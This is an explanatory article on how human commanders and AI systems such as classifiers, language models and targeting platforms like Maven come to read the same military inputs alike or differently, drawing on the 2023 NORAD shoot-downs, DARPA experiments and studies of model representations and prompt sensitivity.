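# Shared interpretation between human and machine operators in military command

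## How AI takes part in military decisions

In military command, shared interpretation means that the people and machines in one decision chain interpret the same inputs in compatible ways. An interpretation covers what is there, what it is doing, and what that implies for the mission. This has become a practical issue because armed forces now put AI systems between their sensors and their commanders. Software sorts radar returns and satellite images, labels objects, ranks threats and drafts plans, and a commander often sees only the final output. Most of the public evidence about this comes from the United States and other NATO members.

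### Commanders, staffs and the common picture

A commander is the officer with lawful authority to direct a given force. Commanders of all but the smallest units have a staff of officers and specialists who collect information, draft options and turn decisions into orders. Headquarters are organised in levels, called echelons, from a whole theatre of war down to a company of soldiers or a flight of aircraft, and each takes direction from the one above.

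The U.S. Army, in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, defines command and control together as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which modifies those conditions as the situation changes. For example, a general exercises command by ruling that no unidentified aircraft may come near a city, and a controller exercises control by moving two fighters north because the aircraft has turned. The distinction doesn't specify who or what does either job, so it is useful for describing a chain of command that includes software.

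Because plans stop fitting the situation and new orders arrive late, commanders also state their intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and desired end, so that subordinates can act sensibly without asking. The U.S. Army made this approach, which it calls mission command, central to its 2012 doctrine. For air defence, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01, Counterair Operations* (2019) sets out centralized control with decentralized execution, in which the lowest possible echelon works out how to achieve the mission. It also warns that modern displays have tempted senior commanders to run missions directly from headquarters.

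Those displays show the common operational picture, but "common" has more than one meaning. Militerm's *COP*, an entry in Estonia's database of military terms, gives two English definitions. One is a single identical display that several commands share, and the other is a picture tailored to each user and drawn from common data. ALSA, a US body that writes procedures for use across the armed services, uses the second definition, in which users filter a shared database to build the view they need. Under this definition, two headquarters can share a common operational picture while seeing different information.

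### One radar contact, from sensor to order

On the afternoon of 11 February 2023, the radars of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, detected an unknown object in Canadian airspace about 70 miles north of the US border. The next day a US fighter shot down an object over Lake Huron. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, described the episode to reporters that night in a briefing the Department of Defense released as *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). People did most of the interpreting, but NORAD has since begun to receive Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), a system that takes over part of this work.

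Machines do the sensing, and they already discard most of what they detect. A radar gets echoes from birds and weather as well as from aircraft, so its operators set "velocity gates" that remove anything slower than a speed chosen with a threat in mind. One of NORAD's generals told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that NORAD had cued its sensors for long-range aircraft and worked on detecting cruise missiles. It changed the filter to let in slower and smaller objects only after a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the continent. Objects then began to turn up, and Pentagon official Melissa Dalton said at a briefing that she thought the radar changes at least partly explained why. Similar objects had presumably drifted past before without appearing on a screen, so nobody later in the decision process could have considered them.

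The next step is fusion, which joins the reports of many sensors into one track per object. CBC2 fuses more than 750 radar feeds in a single interface, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ABMS moves forward on cloud-based C2*. Air battle managers used to consult different screens for different sensors, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, so a machine now does what people did by eye. Fusion will probably hide disagreement between the sources. In 2023 NORAD lost a contact over Montana at sunset, and civil air traffic control had never tracked it. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared, approaching Wisconsin. VanHerck called it likely, though unconfirmed, that the two were the same object. Neither one continuous track nor two separate ones would show an operator that the connection was likely but unconfirmed.

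Classification means deciding what kind of object a track is. The first fighters failed to find the object before dark. Pilots who intercepted it the next day flew past a small, very slow object at high speed, and General VanHerck did not trust any description they could give. He refused to call it a "balloon" and used only the word "object". A person can always decline to classify something, but software can do so only if its designers gave it an "unknown" label and a rule for using it. Machines now do much of this labelling, especially in imagery, and they usually report the chosen label without the second most likely one.

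Then somebody has to decide how urgent the object is compared with everything else that needs attention. Dalton's questions were whether it could attack, whether it might be watching sensitive military sites, and whether it endangered airliners. The Chinese balloon had raised more concern about surveillance but, because of its altitude, less about airliners, and the US had let it drift out to sea before shooting it down. Ranking combines such questions into a single order of urgency, and staff stop seeing whatever ranks lowest. Officials ranked objects by discussion in 2023, but where software scans more reports than a staff could read, it has to make at least the first selection.

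Automation in air defence is now advancing in the recommendation step. CBC2 lets operators create machine-generated courses of action. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF battle network as lethal as ever says C3BM leader*, the Air Force used an event in Las Vegas to work on AI services that match an identified target with the best available weapon. Over Lake Huron, people chose the weapon. A radar-guided missile had poor odds against such a small object. The pilots thought a gun attack was unachievable, and it was also dangerous because they might fly into the object before they saw it. That left a heat-seeking missile. A machine's recommendation can omit reasons like these and give only the resulting choice.

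The decision stays with a person. The Western Air Defense Sector, in *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system*, describes CBC2 as developing courses of action from which leaders choose. In 2023 VanHerck could have ordered an attack on his own authority if the object had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent, for instance by manoeuvring into an attacking position. It had done neither, so the question went to the government, and the president chose to act out of caution. The interpretation of the object had therefore determined who could decide as well as what they were deciding about. Once the decision is made, any remaining doubt about the object is no longer used in the chain, and the pilot treats the object as a target.

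An order conveys a decision but leaves out much of the thinking behind it. VanHerck directed the pilots to check for boats and other aircraft, and left them to choose the weapon and shoot when they were satisfied. CBC2 can also send orders over machine-to-machine connections. A pilot given an order that lacks detail can fall back on the commander's intent, while a machine receiving one has only the message, its programming and whatever data it can access.

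### Classifiers, language models and agents

"AI" covers several kinds of software in this chain, and they go wrong differently.

A classifier takes an input of a fixed type, such as an image, and scores every label on a fixed list. It reports the label with the highest score, often only if that score passes a threshold. If a vehicle scores 0.55 for "truck" and 0.40 for "bus", the display shows a truck. If the list has no entry for balloons, the classifier will never report a balloon. Classifiers are convenient to test because testers can run them on images whose contents they know and count the mistakes.

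A decision-support system prepares information, rankings or options for a person who decides. When it runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply, its outputs are not limited to a fixed list. A staff officer can ask it to summarize forty reports or compare three plans, and it composes an answer. A summary can rarely be checked against a single correct version, and a reader who has not seen the reports will struggle to notice what is missing.

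An agentic system gets a goal and works out the steps to reach it. Richard and colleagues list seven properties that distinguish such systems. The most important for interpretation is that the system decides which sources to query, and so shapes its own information environment. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the common operational picture for a group of warships. It judges where the picture has gaps and queries whichever ship or aircraft seems best placed to fill them. Unlike a classifier, whose input people choose, the agent chooses its own. Richard and colleagues argue that this gives it a share in the decision, because the choice of sources determines what information the commander has to reason with.

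Agents also keep memory from one watch to the next and hand subtasks to other agents in ordinary language, so small variations can build up. If each of ten steps came out as expected 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten would do so only about 60 per cent of the time. In real chains the steps are not independent, because each output becomes the next input. Richard and colleagues based their conclusions on a review of 240 documented testing practices and on reasoning from the properties of agents. They ran no trials, and their scenarios are illustrations.

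### Systems in service

The largest American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a programme of the 2010s that helped analysts search large amounts of video. Google left the work in 2018 and the software company Palantir took it over. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes Maven as a platform that analyses and fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, published by Defense One, reports that Maven also generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards.

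A military staff plans strikes in stages. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places not to strike. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises, and planners and operations officers turn the result into orders. Maven shortens at least some of these stages, but US policy still requires people to select every target. Maven contains several kinds of AI, including models that detect objects in imagery. By March 2026 it also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which Defense One described as an add-on that helps the other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets.

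The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official whose remarks at an event are quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the head of the office that runs Maven, said at the same event that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran. That is roughly 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. The word "helped" does not show how much of the work Maven did, but the pace limits how long anyone can have spent on a typical target. After the strike on a school at Minab, Defense One argued that targeting now happens faster than humans can check it.

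Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. A month later, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the programme, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. By then, the office in charge had become the Super Intelligence Office.

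NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, also from Palantir. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), describes an AI-enabled platform that connects command and control systems across the alliance and can run various AI models, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, notes that the system reached this milestone on 22 June 2026 and that NATO's military headquarters in Europe announced it on 30 June. Some writers date it to August because NATO published the Joint Warfare Centre's account on 12 August. The milestone means that the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command, and a separate board cleared it for the classified network. Neither finding measures whether headquarters make better decisions with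 it. In a 2026 exercise, NATO used the system to automate scripting and the opposing force's responses, but had yet to extend it to all subordinate headquarters.

Agent Network is the newest of the three and the only one its makers present as agentic from the start. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) announced it in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It builds on Palantir's work for Maven, and the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The department said it had "launched" the network but also wrote of testing during development and fielding, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists it as a project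 for agent development and experimentation. Maven is plainly in daily use, but the public record suggests Agent Network is closer to an early rollout.

### In the loop and on the loop

People can be *in* the loop or *on* the loop, where the loop is the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. If a person is in the loop, the system must wait for their approval before it acts. If a person is on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but the person watches and can step in to stop or change what it does.

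The Department of War places Agent Network in the first group, saying that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. For the second group, Richard and colleagues imagine a system that coordinates several echelons and adjusts priorities and resource assignments without waiting for a request. An operator can observe and override the system, but any adjustment the operator misses takes effect.

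Officials usually apply these phrases to the use of force, the last part of the chain, and one system can fit both descriptions. A commander may approve every strike while software filters the returns, merges the tracks, labels the objects and selects which findings become options, all without human approval. If such a system had run in February 2023, a general could have been fully in the loop for the shot over Lake Huron but had no part in setting the velocity gate that determined whether the object was detected at all.

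## What it means for people and machines to share an interpretation

A reading is one party's interpretation of one input, and a divergence is a difference between two readings of the same input. A divergence is detected if someone with authority knows about it, and undetected otherwise. Orders are inputs too. For example, a captain might tell a watch team and its software to report anything unusual. The software could treat "unusual" as statistically rare and flag a harmless research ship, while the watch officer looks for anything that could hurt the convoy.

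### Four levels of sharing

Two parties can match at four levels. This is a working definition, not a doctrinal one.

1. Same data: both parties have received the same inputs, including the same orders.
2. Same picture: from those inputs, both arrive at the same objects, in the same places, with the same identities.
3. Same meaning: both give the same account of what those objects are doing and why.
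4. Same implication for action: given the mission, both take the situation to call for the same response, or for responses that don't get in each other's way.

The last three levels correspond to the three parts of a reading: the object, its activity and its bearing on the mission. The first level makes comparison possible, and armed forces often fail to reach it. In *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control*, Major General Patrick Ellis (2025) wrote that some of the US Army's tactical information sits in a platoon sergeant's notebook or on a piece of cardboard. Neither software nor a commander elsewhere can read it there.

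On a warship escorting a tanker through a strait, the watch officer and a threat-ranking program may receive the same radar and camera feeds but interpret them differently. They can differ about what is there. The program may register two boats running side by side as one vessel, while the officer counts two. If both count two boats, they can differ about what the boats are doing. The program may rank them as an attack because their speed and heading fit its pattern for one, while the officer takes them for fishermen hurrying home. If both identify them as fishermen, they can still differ about what to do. The program may recommend slowing down to avoid a collision, while the officer wants to hold speed because the orders are to stay beside the tanker. Even if they agree on all of this, they may disagree about the next pair of boats.

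Agreement at a higher level can also hide disagreement at a lower one. The officer's decision and the program's recommendation might both be to turn away, one to let fishermen pass and the other to escape an attack. Full shared interpretation requires agreement at all four levels, but a log showing that the operator accepted the recommendation records agreement only at the fourth.

### Seeing the same screen

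In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army officer Richard Farnell argued that dashboards and AI decision aids improve visibility, which organisations mistake for shared understanding. Visibility means people can see what is happening. Shared understanding also requires them to agree on what it means and how to respond, so Farnell's distinction falls between the second level and the third. People looking at the same data can reach incompatible conclusions because they work under different assumptions, authorities and incentives.

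In Farnell's example, an adversary declares a three-day exclusion zone around an island chain. The US commander has to give the president options, such as entering the zone or showing presence just outside it. If the staff begin by asking an AI system for the best course of action, they skip the step where people decide the political aim and how much risk of escalation to accept. The system's plan will contain some answer to those questions anyway. That answer may reflect the view of only one military service, and the others may not notice.

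Farnell also proposes testing for shared understanding by whether the parties can anticipate one another's actions without continuous direction. Applied to software, this would mean that a commander can usually predict what the system will recommend. The essay is an argument, though, and Farnell reports no trials of AI systems.

The best evidence for the distinction comes from experiments in the Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control programme (MDC2), which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran from 2004 to 2007. All the commanders and subordinates in these experiments were human. The US Army was then considering lightly armoured units that would survive by spotting the enemy from far away. DARPA wanted to know whether soldiers could absorb all the information such a unit would need.

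*Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) describes experiments in which US Army soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles and fought simulated battles against an opposing force played by military professionals. One set of software calculated movements, sensor observations and the effects of shooting, while another continuously fused the sensor data into a shared picture on the soldiers' screens. Instruments and observers recorded the true state of the battle, what the soldiers could have known from the available information, and what their talk and actions showed they knew. The researchers could then distinguish sensor failures from failures to interpret what the sensors had found.

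Commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, and they and their staffs often dismissed or misinterpreted correct information. They also overestimated how complete their knowledge was, perhaps because the displays were so good.

The shared picture did not convey the commander's intent either. Commanders often thought their subordinates understood their intent because everything was on the screen, but Kott and colleagues report that the subordinates could not infer it. They had the commander's data and picture but did not know what the commander thought should be done. Subordinates who don't share the intent may be less willing to take the initiative, which mission command requires of them.

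Kott and colleagues don't count how often subordinates failed to understand the commander's intent, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it probably applies to machines too. Software that has only the common picture has no better access to that intent than those subordinates had, and it lacks their years of experience with similar commanders.

Sterling and Burns (2005), in *Battle Command Teams' Workload, Situational Understanding, and Shared Mental Models*, examined whether a networked common picture gives commanders a shared understanding. During a simulation at Fort Knox in June 2004, they surveyed commanders at three levels, roughly division, brigade and battalion. Each commander picked the two most serious threats to the operation from a list of 22 and rated their own understanding of the situation. At the two higher levels, the self-ratings were around 70 per cent of the maximum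 and tended to rise. Agreement about the threats was low and didn't improve over the course of the simulation. It was highest at the level with the least experienced commanders.

This evidence is only suggestive. The teams were new and barely trained, and because the battle was unscripted, there was no right answer to check against. Some of the disagreement may have been sensible, since an aviation commander and a supply commander have different concerns. But the experiment shows that commanders can feel well informed while disagreeing about what threatens them most.

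### Neighbouring concepts

Situation awareness is the concept closest to shared interpretation. In the engineer Mica Endsley's standard account, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. These overlap with picture and meaning in the four-level definition. But situation awareness belongs to one person and researchers usually judge it against the facts, whereas shared interpretation is a relation between two parties and can hold when both are wrong. Endsley's third level also covers only what will happen, not what should be done about it.

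*Shared* situation awareness is closer to shared interpretation, but researchers use the term loosely. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, identify an ambiguity that goes back to work by Albert Nofi. A group may know that its members are all in the same situation, or its members may understand that situation in the same way. Two crews under the same missile attack automatically have the first kind of sharing, but they have the second only if they agree on, say, who is firing. Shared interpretation requires the second kind, as well as agreement about orders and about what to do.

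A mental model is a person's existing idea of how something works, such as how an enemy brigade normally attacks. People use it to interpret an input, and the interpretation they reach is their reading. Shared mental models help to explain why readings match, but they don't guarantee it. Two graduates of the same staff college may disagree if only one of them has seen the latest drone footage, and two people with quite different models can reach the same reading.

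Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something. In a paper on mission command, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff list trust and shared understanding as separate items, and a commander can easily have either without the other. A commander who trusts a system completely may never discover that its interpretations differ from their own, and another may distrust a system whose interpretations nearly always match theirs.

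Explainability concerns whether people can find out how a system got from its input to its output. A good explanation can reveal a difference in interpretation without resolving it. For example, an officer may learn that a program ranked a group of boats by speed and still think they are fishing boats. People can also agree with a system that nobody can explain.

Sharing an interpretation is different from sharing values, which are views about which outcomes matter. Two officers may care equally about protecting civilians but disagree about whether a white van is an ambulance. Opposing generals may agree about where a tank column is going even though they want opposite outcomes. Values enter at the fourth level, where the parties have to weigh the tanker's safety against the risk of a collision. There the definition requires only that both apply the priorities set by the mission and the orders,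 even if their deeper values differ.

### Hard cases

A person and a machine sometimes agree for different reasons. Suppose an analyst and a classifier both label a vehicle as a missile launcher. The analyst has spotted the launch rails, but the classifier is responding to the forest clearing around the vehicle, because most launchers in its training images stood in clearings. The two will disagree when a launcher is parked in a street. A single match is therefore weak evidence of shared interpretation, which has to hold across the range of inputs that the mission is likely to produce. Different reasons can also make agreement more informative. If the classifier had detected a heat signature that the analyst couldn't see, their agreement would be stronger evidence that the vehicle was a launcher than if both had relied on the rails.

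An operator who copies the program's label doesn't share data with the program in the relevant sense, because the program's input was the image and the operator's was the label. The record shows two readings of the image, although only the program made one.

Parties can also agree on a wrong interpretation. In one MDC2 experiment, Kott and colleagues looked at seven episodes in which decision-makers collaborated. Three improved the decision-maker's grasp of the battle, two distracted from something more important, and two reinforced a wrong interpretation. Seven episodes is a tiny sample, but the mechanism is familiar: others go along with a mistaken view, and the person who holds it takes their agreement as confirmation. Under the four-level definition, these people did share an interpretation. Requiring accuracy as well would make the definition hard to apply during an operation, when nobody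 knows the true answer but two interpretations can still be compared. Separating agreement from accuracy also makes it easier to state the danger, which is that a shared error produces no divergence for anyone to detect.

Deliberately different displays challenge the first two levels. The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* includes a vignette in which a leader named Shevchenko requests a strike on a ravine through Delta, a Ukrainian battle management system. Shevchenko sees only the information needed at that moment, while analysts at headquarters work through the full picture. The article presents this asymmetry as good mission command. Kott and colleagues similarly conclude that people should see pictures tailored to their roles to reach a common awareness.

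Defining "same picture" as identical screens would rule out shared interpretation in most headquarters. It is enough for the displays to draw on the same records, agree wherever they overlap, and omit nothing that would change a user's reading. The last condition is hard to meet when software does the tailoring. If the full picture at headquarters included a family sheltering in the ravine, Shevchenko's shorter version would have diverged from it, and Shevchenko would have had no way to notice.

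### Whether a machine can have a reading

One objection to the idea of shared interpretation is that a machine doesn't interpret anything, so it has no interpretation to share. In a concept note that the UK Government published in May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle write that current AI systems can learn things but can't understand them in the way humans do. They cite Robert Pepperell, who argues that human-like understanding requires a kind of consciousness, and an editorial in which Rosalyn Moran, Karl Friston and Yan Yufik conclude that learning machines only deceive people into crediting them with understanding.

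The usual solution is to define a reading by its function. A system's reading of an input is the state that the input produces in the system and that then drives its classification, ranking or recommendation. This state is a set of scores in a simple classifier, and in a person it is whatever leads them to call the boats hostile. The definition applies whether or not the system is conscious, so even a radar's speed filter has a reading of sorts, since it treats slow objects as clutter. Though this may sound odd, that reading kept slow objects off NORAD's screens until February 2023.

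Another DARPA programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), shows that the functional definition is usable. RAID produced software that estimated where hidden enemies were and what they would do next. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments in 2005 that tested whether the software could do this as well as an experienced staff of four. Live commanders fought against an irregular force in computer wargames set in a city. The friendly commander had a human staff in half of the games and the software instead in the other half. Researchers scored the staff and the software mainly by how far their estimates of enemy positions were from the actual positions.

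Kott and colleagues report that the software's average error was significantly lower than the staffs' across the programme's experiments. The staffs tended to settle on a pattern they knew and then discount evidence against it. Comparing the software's estimates with the staffs' did not require deciding whether the software understood the enemy. The comparison was easy partly because positions can be measured in metres, and it would be harder to score two accounts of why the enemy was there.

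The functional definition leaves things out. An officer who identifies a building as a hospital also understands that there are patients inside, that the law protects it, and that ambulances will come and go. A classifier's "hospital" state may do nothing more than put a label on a map. Both use the same word, but the classifier's state has far fewer implications, and the difference becomes apparent only when someone needs one of the missing ones.

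Armies check that subordinates understand their orders by having them explain those orders. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe the confirmation brief, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and explain how they plan to carry out their tasks. This works because a person's explanation and later behaviour usually come from the same understanding. A language model can restate an order well, but its restatement may not reflect what determines its next recommendation. A subordinate also knows that the commander is relying on the answer, and can be held to it.

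Humr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems can't develop shared awareness with people at all, for three reasons. The systems have too few sensors and possible responses to match the variety of their surroundings, they can't reason about what would have happened if things had been different, and they lack "algedonic" feedback, meaning signals that work like pain and pleasure. The first reason is a matter of degree, and it applies to people too, since machines take in data that people can't. The second is weaker now that language models routinely answer what-if questions, although it's uncertain how far those answers reflect what drives the models' other outputs. The third may well be right, but a system can classify a boat as a fishing vessel without being able to suffer if it is wrong. The argument counts against shared awareness, but people and machines could still interpret a situation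 in compatible ways.

Other writers think it is a mistake to treat the person and the machine as separate interpreters. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton (2025) argues that a human-machine team thinks collectively, in a way that differs from human thinking alone, and is therefore a new kind of actor in war. This view has some support in psychology. Humr and colleagues discuss the theory of interactive team cognition, which locates a team's thinking in the communication between its members.

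Layton worries most that the machine's part of the thinking can come to dominate. Software handles quantities such as losses and targets better than it handles an enemy's will to fight, so a team that relies on it may drift towards wars of attrition. Layton points to Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza. People often approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. Layton calls it conceivable but unprovable that software contributed to Ukraine's shift to positional warfare in 2023. The suggestion that Lavender pushed Israel towards attrition is also conceivable but unprovable, because nobody can see how the war would have gone without it.

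If Layton is right, the four-level definition has a problem. An officer who has worked beside a system for a year may have absorbed its habits, and agreement between the officer and the system would then be weak evidence about the situation they are assessing. But Layton's remedy is for designers to choose deliberately how much weight to give the human and the machine. To do that, they need some idea of what each would have concluded alone, so even a team with a joint cognition has two readings worth comparing.

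## Why people and AI systems read the same inputs differently

What someone concludes from an input depends partly on what they believed beforehand. Software also starts with settings and statistics from its developers and training data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how far two readings of the same input can differ because of their starting points alone. The probability before the evidence is called the prior. To apply the rule, you convert the prior to odds and multiply them by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

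### One aircraft, two probabilities

Suppose an unidentified aircraft descends towards a warship and doesn't answer the radio. A hostile aircraft is six times more likely to do this than a harmless one, and the ship's software and its operator both use that ratio. The software's prior probability that the aircraft is hostile is 2 per cent, because one in fifty of the unidentified aircraft in its records was hostile. The operator's prior is 30 per cent, because intelligence officers warned the crew that morning to expect an attack.

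The software's prior odds are 2 to 98. Multiplying by six gives 12 to 98, a probability of about 11 per cent. The operator starts at 30 to 70 and ends at 180 to 70, which is 72 per cent. Both calculations are correct. If the warning was sound, the operator has information that the software lacks, and 72 per cent is the better estimate. If the crew gets such warnings every week and nothing ever happens, the software's estimate is probably closer.

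More evidence would slowly bring the software's and the operator's estimates together, but a ship under attack may not have time to wait for even one more sign. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the software's estimate to 42 per cent and the operator's to 94, and a third would raise them to 82 and 99.

Suppose two officers both accept the figure of 72 per cent. One would treat an aircraft as hostile above 50 per cent and the other only above 90, so the first prepares to fire while the second keeps calling on the radio. They read the aircraft the same way but differ in their values, specifically in how bad they think each mistake would be. A 50 per cent threshold suits someone who thinks shooting down a harmless aircraft is exactly as bad as failing to stop an attack, and a 90 per cent threshold suits someone who thinks it is nine times as bad. Orders and rules of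 engagement are meant to fix the threshold, but people and software can interpret them differently too.

The operator and the software can also interpret the same inputs differently without anyone noticing, when both readings lead to the same decision. If the threshold for firing were 90 per cent, the software's estimate of 11 per cent and the operator's estimate of 72 per cent would both mean holding fire.

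### Training data and fixed categories

Training data largely determines what a classifier treats as normal. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain that a classifier estimates the probability of each label by fitting a function to its training examples. The fit is usually good where examples are dense, but the function also returns answers where they are sparse, and training does not ensure that those answers are accurate. A classifier trained on photographs of tanks in the desert will still assign a label to a tank in snow, possibly with a high score. Most deployed systems also stop learning when their developers release them, so a warning issued that morning has no effect on their output unless someone enters it.

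The training examples also reflect the judgement of the people who labelled them. If labellers marked every man with a rifle as a fighter, the classifier will label farmers as fighters in a valley where farmers carry rifles.

Language models have a version of this problem. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that was asked how a surgeon was related to a boy. The question stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered "mother." That is the answer to an older riddle, common on the web, which relies on readers assuming that surgeons are men. In Bayesian terms, the model's prior for "mother" was so strong that the explicit wording of the question didn't overcome it. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a report that resembles a famous ambush in all but one detail could plausibly mislead a model in the same way.

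Designers add another difference when they choose an AI system's categories. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which Russia anchored a drilling platform near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, with a naval escort. The NATO players had to decide whether this was civilian infrastructure, commercial activity or a military encroachment. An image classifier could correctly label the object "drilling platform" without helping them, because its categories describe what things look like and the players needed to know what the platform was for. Adding a label for "military encroachment" wouldn't solve this, since the same photograph fits all three answers.

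### Features that people do not use

Researchers use an odd-one-out task to find out which features people and classifiers rely on. A person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the others. For a neural network, researchers compare the numbers it computes for each image, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining image as the network's choice.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 4.7 million choices people made about pictures of 1,854 objects with 20 million choices generated from an image classifier called VGG-16. From each set they derived about 70 dimensions that predicted the choices. Two raters then judged whether each dimension concerned meaning, such as being related to food, or appearance, such as being round or green. The human dimensions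 mostly concerned meaning, while the network's leaned much more towards appearance or a mixture of the two, as did those of four other networks. VGG-16 dates from 2014, so the result needs support from newer systems.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature* (Google DeepMind, 2025), tests more recent image models on three kinds of comparison. Some sets of images came from broadly different categories, some came from within one category, and some tested where a category ends. Random choices would match people's choices about 33 per cent of the time.

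| Comparison | How well people agreed with one another | How well unmodified models agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 62% | 36–57% |
| Within one category | 66% | 46–63% |
| At a category boundary | 89% | 70–94% |

The best models matched people well on what belongs in a category but less well on how categories relate to each other. One of them placed lizards close to plants and fruit because of their texture, colour or background. Two of Google's Gemini models, both now old, were trained on language as well as images. They performed about the same as the better image models or slightly better, so learning from text had not removed the difference. Further training on human-like judgements raised agreement on the broad comparisons to 66–69 per cent, which suggests the difference comes largely from how developers train these systems.

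A military classifier could therefore do very well in tests on the objects in its list and still interpret an object outside the list differently from people. It might label a mobile field hospital as a missile battery because both involve large green trucks with masts, whereas a person would think of an ambulance. Applying the findings to military classifiers is an inference, since both studies used photographs of everyday things and neither tested drone footage, radar images or military analysts.

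### Wording

Language models are sensitive to differences in phrasing that a staff officer would hardly notice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) asked five models what the US president should do in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The study scored how far pairs of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones, and treated 0.25 as a sign of real difference. Even when the prompt was the same, two of GPT-4's answers scored 0.73. One advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The other advised spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences, and letting crews use flares and sound cannons.

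Part of that variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature adds randomness to a model's choice of words. Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and wrote twenty versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The answers varied less, but they still differed more than paraphrases of one another would. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

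Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, regard this sensitivity as good news. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days and scored how aggressive its actions were. Adding a 50-word summary of escalation research to the prompt of about 1,800 words lowered the average score by only 8 per cent, but adding an instruction to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered it by 57 per cent. They conclude that users can control escalation with little effort and that calls to restrict these models are premature.

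They may be right about control, although they tested only one model. Their result is more worrying for shared interpretation. If one headquarters adds the instruction and its neighbour doesn't, the same software will give them different advice about the same crisis, and both staffs may not know that a sentence in the prompt is the reason.

### What people bring

The operator's expectation sets the 30 per cent prior, but it can also change how strongly the operator weighs later evidence. If the warning led the operator to treat the descent as twenty times more likely from a hostile aircraft, instead of six, the probability would be about 90 per cent instead of 72, because the warning would have counted once in the prior and again in the weight given to the descent. The human staffs in DARPA's RAID experiments showed a similar bias towards enemy patterns they already knew.

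Stress makes people and AI systems more likely to read the same inputs differently. Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure make decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, but a deadline may still affect it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, twelve of which had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost every game it played without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100 per cent without a deadline to 33 per cent with one. The deadline was only text in the scenario, but it changed how the models behaved. The exact percentages don't mean much, because there were so few games and the scenarios differed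 in other ways too. But a deadline can push a person and a model, or two models, in different directions.

People also have knowledge that isn't in any database. An officer who has spent two years in a strait may know that smugglers cross without lights on moonless nights, while software flags the same boats as an anomaly. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that players come to a wargame with institutional knowledge, unspoken professional beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers and cultures. Some of this may never come out even in an interview, and nobody can give the software a belief that an officer can't put into words.

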